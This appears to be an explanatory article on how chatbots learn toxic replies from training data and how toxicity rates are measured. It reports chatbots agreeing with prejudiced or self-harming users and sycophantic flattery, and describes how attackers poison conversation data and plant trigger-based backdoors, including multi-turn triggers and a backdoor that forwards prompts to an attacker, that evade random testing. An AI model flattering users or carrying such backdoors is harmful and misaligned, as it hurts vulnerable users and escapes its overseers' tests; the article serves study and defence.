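# Toxic chatbot replies from training data: unintended bias and deliberately planted content

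## What toxic replies are and how training data produces them

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, which composes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model learns to predict the next token by training on text that people wrote, much of it on the public web. Some of that text is abusive or prejudiced, and chatbots can reproduce it. A toxic reply is a chatbot response that, in the context of the conversation, is likely to harm or distress a person: an insult, a threat, a slur, a prejudiced remark, or agreement with any of these.

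Toxic material gets into training data in two ways. Some was already in text that people wrote to and about one another, and some was planted by people who wanted a model to learn it. A developer whose chatbot insults its users needs to know how often this happens, how the toxic material got into the data, and what will remove it. The right fix depends on the source, because someone who planted abuse can add more with different wording after the developer filters out the original.

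### How a chatbot learns to reply

Developers first pretrain a chatbot on a large body of text, largely from web crawls, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next token. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset that shapes how it replies. This dataset usually consists of context-response pairs, each holding the last few turns of a conversation and the reply that came next. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) lists Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles among the usual sources of conversation for pretraining, with smaller curated sets for fine-tuning.

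Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, write the goal of training on such pairs as a sum. For a context c and a human reply made of the tokens r₁ to rₙ, training makes this quantity as large as possible:

log P(r₁ | c) + log P(r₂ | c, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token of the human reply, given the context and the preceding tokens of the reply. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so the sum rises towards 0 as the model gets closer to predicting the reply word for word.

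Suppose the training data contains the message "I burned the dinner again" and a friend's reply, "You are hopeless". If each word is one token, a half-trained model might give "You" a probability of 0.2, "are" 0.5 and "hopeless" 0.01. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −6.9. Training on this pair might raise the probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25, which lifts the sum to about −2.8. If the friend had answered "Never mind, order pizza", training would have made that reply more probable instead. The sum measures only how closely the model matches the reply a person gave, whether or not that reply was kind.

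Only the reply's tokens enter the sum. An abusive message followed by a calm answer therefore trains the calm answer, while the same message in the reply position trains the abuse. (In pretraining, every token of a document is something to predict.)

Real datasets hold many answers to similar remarks. If ninety people in a hundred answered the burned dinner kindly and ten answered with the insult, the total over all hundred pairs is highest when the model gives the insult a probability of one in ten. Users will then see the insult about one time in ten if the program picks words at random according to the model's probabilities, and never if it always picks the most probable reply.

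An early experiment shows something close to both outcomes. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) trained two small dialogue models on Twitter conversations, of which an automatic detector marked 3.63% as offensive. When the models drew words at random, the detector marked 4.06% and 3.60% of their replies. With beam search, a method that looks for the most probable whole reply, the figures fell to 0.21% and 0.48%. The detector was crude (it flagged talk of "killing a process" in a technical-support dataset as hate speech), and the models lacked the safety training that came later. Still, the detector's errors are unlikely to explain a gap of sevenfold or more between two settings of the same model.

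Most developers now add training stages that separate good replies from bad ones. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and suitable answers. Preference training uses judgements of which of two replies to the same context is better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. These stages have made general-purpose chatbots much less abusive than their raw data, but they do not fully solve the problem, because companies often fine-tune a finished model again for their own purposes. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation, where the base model is trusted but nobody has vouched for the conversation dataset.

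Some chatbots continue training after release. In dialogue-based learning, the developer periodically fine-tunes the chatbot on its recent conversations with users. Weeks and colleagues explain that this training uses only the users' turns as example replies, because learning from the chatbot's own turns would reinforce its mistakes. The chatbot can therefore learn to repeat one user's words to another.

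### What counts as toxic

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of toxicity. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, quote an influential 2018 definition, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion", and point out that annotators disagree even about whether "I don't like you" is toxic. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, limit the term to offensive language with hateful or violent content. Weeks and colleagues extend it to any language that harms a user. Toxicity percentages based on different definitions are not directly comparable.

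A toxicity classifier, a program that labels text as toxic or not, typically uses the text alone. Berezin and colleagues think the context and audience matter too. They would call an event toxic if the audience perceives a breach of relevant norms and feels stress because of it. On this account, a vicious insult in Chinese does little harm to a recipient who can't read Chinese. The speaker's intent doesn't matter, so a joke meant kindly can be toxic.

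Defining toxicity by the stress it causes is persuasive as a theory of harm but hard to apply, because a developer with a million transcripts cannot measure anybody's stress. Cheruvu and colleagues instead call a chatbot toxic if its responses, interpreted within the last few turns, could cause harm or distress, which a rater can judge from the transcript. This definition relies on the raters' norms, and Berezin and colleagues describe the risk that people and programs that see text out of context will flag dialect and reclaimed slurs but miss coded abuse.

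Social bias, which overlaps with toxicity, is a systematic prejudice for or against a group, whether in text or in a model's replies. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it more broadly, as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, and lists toxicity as one of several harms under that heading. Some toxic replies, such as "You are hopeless", don't involve a group. A chatbot that suggests nursing to girls and engineering to boys over a thousand conversations shows social bias, even if no single reply contains a word that a classifier would catch.

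### Starting abuse, agreeing with it, and failing a person in danger

Dinan and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot's reply can do harm, two of which are the instigator effect and the yea-sayer effect. In the instigator effect, the chatbot itself produces the harmful content. They also call this the Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 for its offensive language. In the yea-sayer effect, the chatbot agrees with a user's harmful remark or answers it inadequately. In their example, a user claimed that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Microsoft's chatbot Zo joined in the complaint about women.

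The impostor effect covers unsafe advice given when someone's safety is at stake, such as in a medical emergency or a conversation about self-harm. In one exchange that Dinan and colleagues reproduce, a person taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until ten.

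In training data, abuse that could teach a model to instigate is usually visible in the reply itself. A classifier that reads replies without their contexts will often miss toxic agreement, because a reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless without the hateful statement before it. A breezy answer to a message about self-harm may look even more harmless. Dinan and colleagues therefore doubted that data was the whole cause. They cited an experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive language but still responded badly to abusive users. They concluded that better data and modelling choices could reduce instigation, but that the other two failures required a system that could recognise its situation.

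Models have become far better at recognising situations since 2021, but the failures persist. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health. They failed 43.3% of the criteria, and 24.9% when the testers added a prompt written with teenagers in mind. Many of those criteria cover problems other than toxic replies, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot, but even with the prompt the chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk. Agreeing with users can also be dangerous when no prejudice is involved. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, and a chatbot's constant agreement can lead even that user into delusion.

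Later classifications make finer distinctions. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which draws on conversations with the companion app Replika, classifies the chatbot's role in a harm by who started it and how directly the chatbot took part. *MHSafeEval* (2026) applies similar roles to AI counsellors, and separates a counsellor who supplies methods to a client with murderous thoughts about a boss from one who only tells the client to go ahead. Dinan and colleagues' coarser scheme is usually enough for tracing replies back to training data, since a searcher can use it to decide whether to look at the reply alone or at the whole pair.

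### Unintended and planted toxicity

In 2023 Virginia Tech described a project at the university to measure and reduce toxicity in chatbots. It said that toxic language enters training data in ways that are "either incidental or intentional". Bimal Viswanath, the computer scientist in charge, called the incidental kind "learned behavior", the result of toxic speech already present in text from the internet. This toxicity is unintended because nobody put the speech in the data to affect a model, whereas planted toxicity comes from material that someone added so that a model would learn it.

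The security term for planting content in training data is data poisoning, and it has two main forms. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make replies toxic across all kinds of input. A backdoor makes the chatbot abusive only when the input contains a trigger, which is a chosen word, phrase or topic. Cheruvu and colleagues list four ways an attacker can poison data: sharing a poisoned dataset in an online repository, posting toxic conversations on forums that developers scrape, supplying data to a developer under contract, and posing as ordinary users of a chatbot that learns from them. They also include a fifth, "incidental" form that involves no attacker, as when a developer collects conversations from forums known for abuse. Security writers generally use "poisoning" only for deliberate acts, which is clearer.

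Unintended bias and deliberately planted content differ in whether someone meant to make the chatbot toxic, and the text itself need not show this. Two identical context-response pairs contribute identical terms to the training loss, whoever wrote them and why. If planted toxicity affects a model differently, the difference must come from the planter's choices, such as how many examples to insert, in which contexts, and next to what trigger. Those choices can leave evidence of planting that a single insult cannot provide.

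When a chatbot trains on its conversations, abuse from a user who swears at it for fun adds unintended toxicity, but the same words are planted content if the user hoped the bot would repeat them to strangers. Dinan and colleagues cite estimates that between 5 and 30 percent of what users say to chatbots is abusive. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) distinguish users who merely use toxic language from those who deliberately try to teach a chatbot bad behaviour. In a sample of conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3, paid raters judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. The raters saw only what people had typed, so they had to guess at the users' motives.

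Propaganda is written deliberately, but its target is human readers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long stretches of wording shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Only 12% of these came from known government or news sites; the rest came from elsewhere on the web. After they further pretrained the open model Llama 2 on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They write that the mechanism resembles data poisoning but "does not necessarily require intent".

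Praise for a government is not a toxic reply, so the study is more relevant to how content enters training data than to abuse. Prejudice can enter the same way. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filter Russian-language web text partly because Russian law suppresses dissent from the state's position on subjects such as LGBT rights, which leaves a one-sided sample for models to learn from. A sample can also become more one-sided without an increase in propaganda. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state-controlled outlets' share of all state media pages in English web crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the last steep rise mainly to independent broadcasters blocking the crawlers. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of all crawled pages in 2025.

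Propaganda written for people counts as unintended under the definition above, however carefully it was designed to manipulate them. It would no longer count as unintended if a government published it with language models in mind, which Waight and colleagues think states have a real incentive to do. The pages might look exactly the same in both cases.

| | Unintended toxicity | Planted toxicity |
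|---|---|---|
| Origin | Abuse and prejudice that people wrote for other people | Material that someone inserted so that a model would learn it |
| Typical place of entry | Web text in pretraining; forum and social-media conversations in fine-tuning; rude users' messages in learning after release | Shared or purchased datasets; posts on sites that developers scrape; messages from false users in learning after release |
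| Expected effect on replies | Toxic replies mainly in contexts like those where people were abusive, and occasionally after harmless input | Indiscriminate poisoning: more toxic replies across all input. Backdoor: toxic replies when the trigger appears, ordinary ones otherwise |

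## Measuring how often a chatbot replies toxically

The response toxicity rate is the percentage of test inputs to which a chatbot gives a toxic reply. If 12 of 1,000 inputs draw a toxic reply, the rate is 1.2%. Weeks and colleagues use it to score attacks on chatbots, but it works just as well for chatbots that nobody has attacked. The rate depends heavily on which inputs the tester chose, how the chatbot picked its replies, and who or what judged them.

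### Running a test

A tester needs three groups of messages. Ordinary messages, such as small talk and requests for recipes, show what most users will encounter. Toxic messages show how the chatbot handles abuse and hateful opinions. Harmless messages on sensitive topics, such as immigration or a user's weight, need a separate group because a polite question can also draw a toxic reply.

Weeks and colleagues took their clean inputs from PersonaChat, a dataset of friendly conversations between paid workers. They took their toxic inputs from Reddit threads in which one toxic comment had followed another. These inputs were the most likely to draw a toxic reply, so the rate of toxic replies to them is probably higher than a typical rude user would see.

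The tester then collects replies at the settings that real users get. Henderson and colleagues' Twitter experiment showed that drawing words at random can sharply raise the rate of toxic replies. Sampling several replies to each input helps catch occasional toxic replies. However, five replies to each of 200 inputs are less informative than one reply to each of 1,000 inputs, because replies to the same input tend to be alike.

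A judge, either a person or a program, reads each reply with the preceding turns and labels it toxic or not. The tester reports a separate rate for each group of inputs. When Cheruvu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned chatbots on 1,000 clean and 1,000 toxic contexts, the clean ones drew almost no toxic replies. A combined rate would have been about half the rate for toxic contexts, only because the groups were the same size.

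### A million messages from 4chan

In 2022 Si and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a small version of BlenderBot, with about 90 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and on TwitterBot, with more than 700 million. Both chatbots are now long out of date. They gave the chatbots a million comments from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, which is notorious for abuse, and a million from Reddit. They scored every comment and reply separately with Perspective, a free Google service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic.

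The small BlenderBot's results on the 4chan comments, as shares of all pairs of comment and reply, were as follows.

| | Toxic reply | Clean reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment | 3.17% | 24.98% | 28.15% |
| Clean comment | 5.21% | 66.64% | 71.85% |

The response toxicity rate for toxic comments is 3.17 divided by 28.15, or about 11%. For clean comments, it is 5.21 divided by 71.85, or about 7%. Toxic comments were thus about one and a half times as likely to draw a toxic reply, but clean comments drew 62% of all toxic replies because they were much more common.

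On comments from Reddit's film forum, the same chatbot replied toxically to only 4.0% of toxic comments and 0.5% of clean ones. A clean comment from 4chan was about 14 times as likely to draw a toxic reply as a clean comment from the film forum. Topic explains some of this difference, since many of the clean 4chan comments that drew toxic replies were about race, gender or politics. Scoring errors probably explain some of it too. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the scoring service and reports that it systematically misses implicit hate speech. Some of the 4chan comments scored as clean were probably hateful. If so, the 7% figure overstates how often the chatbot replied toxically to harmless comments.

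Which chatbot replied toxically more often depended on the inputs. With 4chan comments, TwitterBot had a higher rate of toxic replies than BlenderBot after toxic comments (15%) but a lower rate after clean ones (4%). With Reddit comments, its rate was higher after both.

Si and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an older language model, to write clean messages that would provoke toxic replies. About 23% of its messages drew toxic replies from TwitterBot, compared with 4% of the clean 4chan comments. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but its success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will get toxic replies, because they don't choose their words to provoke the chatbot.

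### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies are toxic, a true rate of 1%. A classifier with 66% recall flags 66 of them. If it also flags 0.5% of the 9,900 clean replies, that adds about 50 false alarms. Only 66 of the 116 flagged replies, or 57%, are then toxic.

The recall in this example is realistic. Weeks and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 65.9% and a precision of 95.8% on its test data. But precision depends on how common toxicity is. The table shows the results the example classifier would give for three chatbots.

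| True toxicity rate | Share of replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.57% | 12% |
| 1% | 1.16% | 57% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 97% |

When 1% of replies are toxic, the flagged share is close to the truth because misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Below about 1.4%, the classifier overestimates toxicity, and above that it underestimates it. Weeks and colleagues tuned their classifier for high precision because they preferred to underestimate toxicity. That reasoning works for a heavily poisoned chatbot, but for a nearly clean one, even a few false alarms can outnumber the toxic replies.

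A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which can be written as:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (1.155 − 0.5) ÷ (66 − 0.5), or 1%. To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of replies that includes many the classifier did not flag. A small error in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If that rate were really 1% instead of 0.5%, the same share of flagged replies would mean a true toxicity rate of only 0.24%.

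*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell good replies from bad. Reusing the judge's error rates for a different chatbot assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both, which is doubtful if one chatbot swears and the other expresses prejudice politely.

No formula can correct the results of a judge that misses most of what it is meant to detect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, a language-model judge with a recall of roughly 20% reported no defects in one batch of conversations. With recall that low, a result at or near zero is almost no evidence that the conversations were sound.

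### Rare replies and hidden triggers

Even a perfect judge can't detect toxic replies that don't come up in the test. If a chatbot replies toxically to 0.1% of inputs, the chance that 1,000 inputs draw no toxic replies is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. At that rate, a chatbot that sends a million replies a day could pass the test and still send a thousand toxic replies daily. With a judge that has 66% recall, the chance of missing the problem rises to 52%.

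If a chatbot replies toxically to one input in 1,000, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of finding no toxic replies, and a test of 3,000 has a 5% chance. As a rule of thumb, if none of n inputs draws a toxic reply, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes even larger samples. Ten toxic replies to 1,000 inputs are compatible with any true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a drop from ten to five after a repair could easily be due to chance.

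These measurements assume that the test inputs resemble what users will send, so they can miss a backdoor if the test inputs lack its trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes this problem for a different planted behaviour, in which a model secretly forwards users' prompts to an attacker. Random sampling easily exposes a model that does this on every input, but a model that does it only in response to a trigger otherwise looks normal.

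If the trigger is a word that occurs in one message in 100,000, a test with 1,000 random messages has about a 1% chance of including it. Without the word, a backdoored chatbot and a clean one can give the same replies, so a good score is no evidence against a backdoor. A much larger test hardly helps. A million messages would contain the word about ten times, but a judge with a 0.5% false-positive rate would also wrongly flag about 5,000 replies as toxic, making the ten triggered replies hard to find.

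A backdoor's trigger can be split across several turns of a conversation. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024), the chatbot gives a toxic reply only once every part of the trigger has appeared. A test that sends each message in a separate conversation cannot set off such a backdoor, however many messages it sends.

### Choosing a judge

The simplest way to detect toxic replies is to check them against a list of forbidden words. This takes little compute and anyone can check how it works, but it flags replies that quote a slur to condemn it and misses most replies that agree with a toxic statement.

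Perspective was trained on comments that people had labelled, so it can recognise some insults that contain no listed word. Many published toxicity rates depend on it, but Hartmann and colleagues describe serious faults in those measurements. Perspective ignores the conversation around a text and scores only the first 501 characters, which would cover just the opening of many current chatbot replies. In an early evaluation by its own developers, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

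Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs Perspective, also retrained it without version numbers. When researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A chatbot measured before and after such an update could appear to improve even if its replies stayed the same.

Perspective still operates in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to another. Anyone who wants to compare new results with old Perspective scores has until then to rescore the old replies. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference. They also warn that the obvious replacements have similar faults. The free classifier Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service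 without changing the model name that users specify.

Classifiers trained on comments also do badly on the way people talk to chatbots. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled about 10,000 messages that users had sent to a chatbot and found 7.2% of them toxic. Perspective had a precision of 90.9% but a recall of 2.7% on these messages, so it would have put the toxic share at about 0.2%. These were users' messages, but chatbot replies can be just as indirect. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined Robert, a chatbot in China. Its replies had low average Perspective scores, but some users found its jokes mocking, and it sometimes answered mentions of self-harm in a lighthearted tone.

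A language model can judge a reply in context and follow a written definition of toxicity. That makes it the best choice for detecting toxic agreement and careless answers to people in distress, provided that someone checks its judgments properly. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge replies from the companion app Replika, and GPT-5's labels matched human ones in 86.8% of 250 cases. A judge that called every reply harmless would probably have scored nearly as well, at about 85%, because GPT-5 judged only 15.2% of all the replies harmful. If all of GPT-5's mistakes were false alarms, the true share of harmful replies would be about 2%, and if all were misses, about 28%. Precision and recall would have narrowed this range. *AICompanionBench* (2026) is a benchmark for testing language-model judges on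 conversations with companion apps.

Human judges also disagree with one another. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022), three paid workers rated each of 300 provoked replies. Their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They rated around 20% of the replies toxic, close to Perspective's figure. Judges can therefore reach similar rates without agreeing on which replies are toxic, which matters to a developer who wants to trace particular replies back to the training data.

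The practical approach for most developers is to have a language model judge every reply in context and have people label a random sample, including replies the model did not flag as toxic. Developers should keep the model's version and instructions fixed, and publish both. Hartmann and colleagues prefer human labels wherever possible, or classifiers whose weights anyone can download, because no company can change those without notice.

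### Rates for current chatbots

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report the broadest recent figures in *ShareChat*. They collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly by October 2025 and ran two automatic detectors on the replies.

| Chatbot | Replies flagged by Detoxify | Replies flagged by OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |
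| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| All five | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Claude has the highest rate of toxic replies according to Detoxify but a slightly below-average rate according to OpenAI's service. Only 946 of the conversations were with Claude, and Yan and colleagues counted replies with Detoxify scores as low as 0.1 as toxic. Detoxify also scores profanity as toxic regardless of its purpose, so some flagged replies may be fiction the user asked for. The evidence is firmer for Grok, whose rate is above average on both detectors, but people may share different kinds of conversations from different chatbots.

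In each of the five, conversations with more toxic user messages had more toxic replies. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.66, where 1 means that ranking the conversations by user toxicity or by reply toxicity gives the same order. Yan and colleagues conclude that toxic users prompt toxic replies, although a shared topic, such as a violent story that the user and chatbot are writing together, could produce the same pattern.

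The conversations cover 95 languages, but the published rates are not broken down by language. English accounts for 62% of the conversations, so a chatbot could be much more toxic in a less common language without changing the average much. Detoxify works in only seven languages, and Yan and colleagues had to leave out more than a quarter of the messages when they used it.

Companion apps have much higher rates in tests designed to expose their weaknesses. Juneja and Lomidze had a language model play nine users, including people with depression or an eating disorder and a member of the misogynist incel community. The simulated users led Replika through 25 risky scenarios, and GPT-5 judged 15.2% of its 1,674 replies harmful. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, GPT-5 judged 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful.

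These figures don't measure how often the apps harm their ordinary users, and some of the harms, such as encouraging people to share bank details, fall outside toxicity as defined here. Many of the others involve toxic agreement. When the simulated incel resented women, Replika agreed that women never consider their effect on "guys like you". When a user with an eating disorder planned to go a day without food, Replika promised support "no matter what". In three of the four eating-disorder scenarios, more than half the replies were harmful, while the scenario with active suicidal thoughts produced no harmful replies. Each figure comes from only a few dozen replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

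Replika was hardly ever hostile, so it would have scored very well on a test that looked only for insults. An emotion classifier found anger, annoyance and disgust each in fewer than 1% of its replies, and GPT-5 classed 90.9% of them as supporting or mirroring the user.

It is hard to tell how much rates have changed since 2022. Yan and colleagues' 3.2% is lower than the 5.18% and 4.12% reported for two earlier collections of chatbot conversations, but the users and collection methods differed. It is within the 1% to 4% range that Si and colleagues found for replies to Reddit comments, depending on the chatbot and forum, but their study used different inputs and a different judge. A fair comparison would give the old BlenderBot, which Meta released publicly, and a current chatbot the same inputs and score their replies with the same judge.

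## How ordinary human conversation makes a chatbot toxic

A chatbot trained on ordinary human conversation learns to copy the abuse in it. It also learns to agree with other people's abuse, and to associate certain groups with hostile or demeaning words even where nobody used a slur.

### Copying abuse

Besides Twitter, Henderson and colleagues ran their detector on three other conversation datasets that researchers commonly used to train dialogue systems. The table compares these results with those for HRED and VHRED, their two Twitter models.

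| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit political discussions | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Technical support for the Ubuntu operating system | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED replies, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED replies, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED replies, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
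| VHRED replies, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |

The political discussions had about 35 times as much offensive language as the support chats, so the amount depends heavily on the subject of the conversation.

As in the burned-dinner example, random sampling reproduces abuse at roughly the rate people used it in similar contexts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one for each possible next word, each as long as that word's probability. The two Twitter models were replying to Twitter messages, and would probably have been more offensive on 4chan and less so in a support chat. Similarly, Si and colleagues' chatbots replied toxically far more often to 4chan comments than to film fans.

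Beam search involves no chance. The program keeps a small number of partial replies, say ten, and extends each with every possible next word. It then keeps the ten most probable results and repeats this until the replies are complete. This method tends to exclude insults because they vary so much. Suppose the possible replies to a message include 40 different insults, each with a probability of 0.1%, and the most probable reply is "lol", at 5%. Random sampling produces an insult 4% of the time, whereas beam search should always return "lol". However, if one stock insult were the most common answer to a message, beam search would return it every time.

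Few current chatbots benefit from this effect. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search because the most probable reply is often bland and repetitive. The usual method is now top-p sampling, which draws each word from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, typically 0.90 to 0.95.

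A small change in p can determine whether an insult is possible. Suppose the model's reply to the burned dinner starts with "Never" (as in "Never mind") with a probability of 0.92, or with "You" (as in "You are hopeless") with a probability of 0.08. If p is 0.90, "Never" is enough to fill the set, so the model cannot choose the insult. If p is 0.95, the set has to include both words, and the insult has an 8% chance.

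Most systems also have a temperature setting, T, which changes the probabilities before the draw:

new probability of a word ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

The program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a kind word has a probability of 0.9 and an insulting one 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the chance of the insult to 2.5%, and a temperature of 1.2 raises it to 14%.

These settings can still matter after safety training. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only settings such as temperature made safety-trained models give substantially more harmful replies. But the effect depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found no discernible difference in harmfulness for fine-tuned models based on Mistral, an open model.

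### Learning to agree

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied how people and chatbots respond to offensive comments. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half of them from forums known for toxicity. They chose 1,000 threads at random and the other 1,000 because a classifier had scored the last comment as offensive. They then generated one reply to each thread with DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and another with GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model.

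Five paid workers read each thread. They marked which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with the earlier ones, disagreed or stayed neutral. A label counted if at least two workers chose it. The workers often disagreed about stance, but their combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 threads.

People agreed with offensive comments 41.62% of the time and with safe ones 12.89% of the time. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues then ran automatic classifiers on five million threads and found that Reddit users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones. They counted only the stance classifier's most confident labels, but it was poor at recognising agreement, so the threefold difference is approximate.

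They suggest that Reddit users hesitate to respond to an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Suppose 1,000 people read a hateful comment, and 100 of them agree with it. If 10% of those who agree reply, but only 1% of the others do, the comment gets ten replies in agreement and nine from everyone else. More than half the replies agree with the comment, although only a tenth of its readers do. A model trained on this thread learns only from the 19 replies, with no information about the 981 readers who didn't respond.

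Another possible explanation is that people post hateful comments where most readers already share their views. Baheti and colleagues didn't survey readers, so they could not tell how much each factor contributed, but a chatbot would learn the same habit either way.

Removing swear words does little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with offensive comments. DialoGPT's developers had filtered out threads that contained offensive phrases, but the workers still judged 179 of its 2,000 replies offensive, compared with 389 of GPT-3's. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of Reddit users'. The filter seems to have removed most of the swearing but left other kinds of offence.

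A chatbot trained on polite conversations can still agree with offensive comments. Facebook's Blender, an early version of BlenderBot, learned from 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then from about 5,000 polite conversations. When annotators compared it with DialoGPT on 250 offensive threads, they judged 13.6% of Blender's replies offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. However, Blender agreed with the offensive comment 26.0% of the time and DialoGPT only 21.2%. Many of Blender's replies began with phrases such as "I know right?".

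Blender also used beam search, which had removed nearly all the offensive language from Henderson and colleagues' models. Beam search looks for the most probable reply, which favours generic answers, and a generic answer to an angry comment is often agreement. The polite conversations might explain Blender's agreement equally well, because people rarely contradict a stranger they are being friendly to. The comparison could not separate these two causes.

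Current chatbots can also learn to agree from preference training. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models approved of the behaviour in 42% of the cases where human readers had judged it wrong. The preference-training datasets also rewarded this kind of flattery. Raters who choose between replies thus influence chatbots much as Reddit users do when they decide whether to respond.

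*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how models evaluated an opinion on its own with how they replied to a user who held it. When Llama disagreed with an opinion in its evaluation, it partly agreed in its reply to the user 46.8% of the time. GPT-5 switched from disagreement to taking no position in 17.6% of such cases. The models could evidently identify an opinion as problematic and still give its holder a softer answer. Many of the opinions involved misinformation rather than prejudice, but softening a reply to a racist remark in the same way would produce toxic agreement.

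### Prejudice without slurs

A model also learns which words tend to appear together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words do so than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose a collection of a million sentences contains "Muslims" in 1,000 and "dangerous" in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about two sentences. If they appear together in 20, that is 10 times the expected number, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. None of the 20 sentences needs to contain a slur. Some may even condemn the prejudice, since "It's wrong to call Muslims dangerous" also contains both words.

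*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared such associations with the preferences of two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The tests used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly when the training text associated its words more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length.

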